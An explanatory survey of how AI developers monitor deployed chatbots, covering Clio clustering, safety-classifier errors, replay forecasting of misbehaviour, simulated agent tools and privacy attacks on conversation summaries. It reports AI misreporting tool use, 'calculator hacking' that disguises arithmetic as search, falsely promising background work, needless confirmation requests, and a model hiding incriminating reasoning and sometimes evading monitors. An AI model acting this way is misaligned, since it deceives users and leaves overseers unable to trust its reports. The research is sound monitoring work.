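To find gaps in an evaluation set, a developer first needs to know what users ask, preferably without having staff read private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and used on conversations with its chatbot, Claude:

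1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task that the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups summaries whose embeddings are close together.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The system sorts the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.

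Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Real conversations are probably messier than synthetic ones, and the researchers warn that the clustering can handle rare topics badly.

In a sample of a million Claude conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Coding was also common in the public collections, but WildChat contained many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to probe what models can and will do. An evaluation set built from either collection would give these uses too much weight for a service like Claude.

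Grouping conversations can also reveal misuse that no single conversation would show. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but Anthropic investigated the accounts and removed them after concluding that they were working together.

### Where safety classifiers fire too often or too rarely

Anthropic also runs classifiers that flag conversations that appear to break its rules. To look for patterns in the classifiers' mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratings accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

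Clusters with low ratings and many flags pointed to false alarms. They included:

- Requests for help with résumés and job applications, possibly because these contain personal details, which are also common in banned attempts to track people.
- Programming questions related to security or networking.
- Combat statistics for creatures in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to content the classifiers had missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

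This kind of search can find mistakes that sampling by classifier score would miss. OpenAI's moderation team found rare harmful messages partly by labelling those that its classifier scored highly, but such a sample would rarely include an explicit translation with a low score.

The ratings are not reliably correct, although the researchers treated them as correct for this analysis. When a rating and the classifier disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If both make the same mistake, it goes unnoticed. An operator would still need people to check a sample from each suspicious cluster.

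The paper does not say how many résumés or translations were in the classifiers' training data, so it is also unclear how far poor coverage caused these mistakes. If the explanation for the résumés is correct, the classifiers had learned to treat personal details as a sign of tracking. Adding correctly labelled harmless résumés might fix that, but adding more examples of tracking might make it worse.

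### Finding failures through users' reactions

A rating for concerning content does little to catch failures that nobody thought to include in the instructions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find such failures from the way users respond. OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause this and grouped the diagnoses to find common themes.

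Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and kept insisting on its answer. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

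A third user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows without asking what the user meant. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported the loss. Requests for Excel macros are common, so a coverage warning would probably not have flagged this one.

Even if violations are twice as common in conversations where users' moods worsen, checking only those conversations can miss most violations. Suppose moods worsen in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the others. The 500 conversations then contain 10 violations and the other 9,500 contain 95, so a perfect judge that read only the first group would miss about 90% of the violations. People who believe a false answer, or enjoy a flattering one, may show no displeasure. Sheahan does not report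 how often moods worsened or how common violations were, so readers cannot calculate the share of violations that the method finds.

Sheahan tested the judges on live conversations and on people's attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But problem cases were more common in this test than in live traffic, so the judges' precision on ordinary conversations would probably be lower.

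### Replaying old conversations with a new model

User reactions can reveal a failure only after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe how OpenAI forecasts the rate of misbehaviour beforehand:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
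2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions, called a grader, to measure how often each known kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to live conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The method assumes that people will send the new model much the same messages as they sent the old one. The grader looks for errors in the new model's answers, whereas a coverage measure infers them from the inputs.

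Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the latest release, GPT-5.4, and tested the method retrospectively on the earlier ones. Eleven of the 20 kinds concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, and the other nine included inventing facts and misreporting what a tool had done. The replayed conversations were realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and at least 98.9% of the items in conventional evaluations.

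The researchers compared the forecasts with results from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", past user requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three model changes, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model's failure rate on the test was 0.0%, so the test could not predict a change in either direction.

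For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

Failure rates on hard prompts can be a misleading guide to live traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for help with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses on live traffic. Replay correctly predicted that the live rate would fall. The hard prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

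The exact rate was harder to forecast than its direction. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool use | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
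| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and live rates of misbehaviour across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The high correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and a forecast that got only those differences right would also have a high correlation. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 87 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm.

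Assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level worked about as well as replay. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the researchers found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

Williams and colleagues stress the result for large changes because these matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. A large forecast change could be real, as with misreporting tool use, or come from a fault in the replay, as with calculator hacking.

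The timing of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the replay software and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made replay look worse.

### Changed inputs and an unfaithful replay

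A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce the live system. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations after release. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

Forecast / live rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / live rate)

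The first ratio compares results from the same model and replay software on different conversations, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The second compares replay with live use on conversations from the same traffic, so it measures how faithful the replay is. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, replay on new conversations gives 30, and the live rate is 60. Changed inputs then account for a factor of 1.5 and the replay for a factor of 2, so the forecast is a third of the live rate. If the live rate were 20, the two errors would cancel out and the forecast would look accurate.

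If the replay had been perfectly faithful, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 and the live rate was 35.2. Changed inputs can explain a factor of at most 2.5, so the replay accounts for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the live system's, a problem they have since fixed.

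This is unusually direct evidence on how much a change in traffic affects a chat model's errors. The old conversations ended about six weeks before the new ones began, and with the same model, no category's rate differed between the two sets by more than about 2.5 times. A difference of that size is still large enough to matter for a serious harm, but replacing the model could matter more. On conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, GPT-5.4 misreported its tool use about three times as often as GPT-5.2 had live. A measure based only on the inputs could not have predicted this increase.

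The result may not hold when a new model changes what people use it for. Williams and colleagues warn against applying it when a model's capabilities change greatly, and they add that new tools, world events and seasonal habits may also make old conversations a poor guide.

For a typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these deployments, so changes in user behaviour may explain only part of the variation. The researchers now think that replaying only the most recent conversations would have been better.

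Replay can also find new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed responses would have found it before release. This is a single retrospective example of a fairly common failure, so it is weak evidence that the search would find rare ones.

### Replaying agents and their tools

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

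The imitator had the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator lacked the extra information, this happened 11.6% of the time.

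OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers use the agent differently.

In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), developers ran batches of 100 simulated conversations with customer-service agents in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before customers saw them. Tools that would change a customer's records returned invented responses instead, so the simulation could show, for example, that an agent had requested a refund correctly, but not what the payment system would then do.

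### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. Its creators collected them in 2023 and 2024 by giving free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on these replays were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

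The average error understates the errors in some categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the test with five models and looked separately at six categories related to agents, such as misreporting tool use and promising background work. The errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to interpret because the post also gives an average error of only 3.6 times for a set of eight categories that includes all six. The two figures must have been calculated differently, so 37 is better treated as evidence of a large gap than as a precise measurement.

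Some gap is to be expected, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, 3% were only a greeting, and few resembled a long task with many tools. Low coverage was still useful here as a sign that the forecast of the model's performance was unreliable, though not that the model itself performed badly.

Outsiders usually cannot see the reasoning a model writes before it answers, either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for the eight categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A confident answer may look the same whether or not the model expressed doubts in its reasoning.

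A related problem arose in 2026, when Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude traffic. Each study used Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, to analyze about 250,000 conversations. With this tool, a researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The researchers see only the resulting categories and their shares, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use than WildChat. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the Claude conversations.

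### Traffic and failures that monitoring misses

Even a company with its own logs does not examine all of its traffic. In their main study, Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software that uses the models directly, Codex, temporary chats, users who had not allowed their data to be used, and every conversation with an attached file. Anthropic's pilot also left out business customers and software that connects directly to Claude.

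The missing traffic can greatly change the overall failure rate. Suppose a company leaves out 40% of its traffic and finds 10 failures per 100,000 responses in the rest. If the excluded traffic has the same rate, the overall rate is also 10. If its rate is 50, perhaps because the model often misreads attached spreadsheets, the overall rate is 26. Sampling more of the included conversations would not show which is true.

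Replay also cannot reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. If a replay of 100,000 WildChat conversations found no failures, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 per 100,000.

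Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If so, finding nothing rules out new kinds with a rate above roughly 1 in 35,000. They suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the unequal sampling, but replaying cannot reveal a failure that only a new product feature would trigger.

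A forecast can also match the measured live rate when both are wrong. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 may match the measured rate even though the true rate is 200 per 100,000. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it does not show whether the grader is accurate.

Graders that rely on a model's written reasoning can also miss misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't reveal. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers pushed it to. The grader for the Codex tasks read the same kind of reasoning, so some of the 53% drop in flags may have occurred because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see. Astra probably did misbehave less, though, because it did better in tests that checked its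 actions, such as whether it tried to get around a blocked command.

### Privacy limits on monitoring

Protecting users' privacy limits how closely an operator can examine live traffic. For general research, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a language model removes any cluster description that contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues checked a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. The minimum cluster size also removes rare uses, so Anthropic drops the minimum for safety investigations, where it also lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

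These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak but do not guarantee privacy. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations as targets. They assumed an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the data. The published summaries revealed the person's illness in up to 65% of cases. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

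Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. An outside audit of its 2026 pilot did not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations to expose someone, an attack that becomes more plausible as Anthropic publishes summaries and gives more researchers access. Annamalai's team did not attack the live system, so the 65% figure does not measure the risk to Claude users.

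*Urania* (2025) presents an alternative based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The system groups conversations with a private clustering method and uses common keywords to describe each group. In the researchers' tests, evaluators preferred its summaries to those from a version without differential privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used the system to study requests to its image generator without staff looking at the images or conversations.

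The same guarantee makes the method unsuitable for finding a serious failure that happened to only one person, because one person's conversations can barely affect the published results. To find such a failure, an operator would need a separate process in which someone is allowed to read the conversation.
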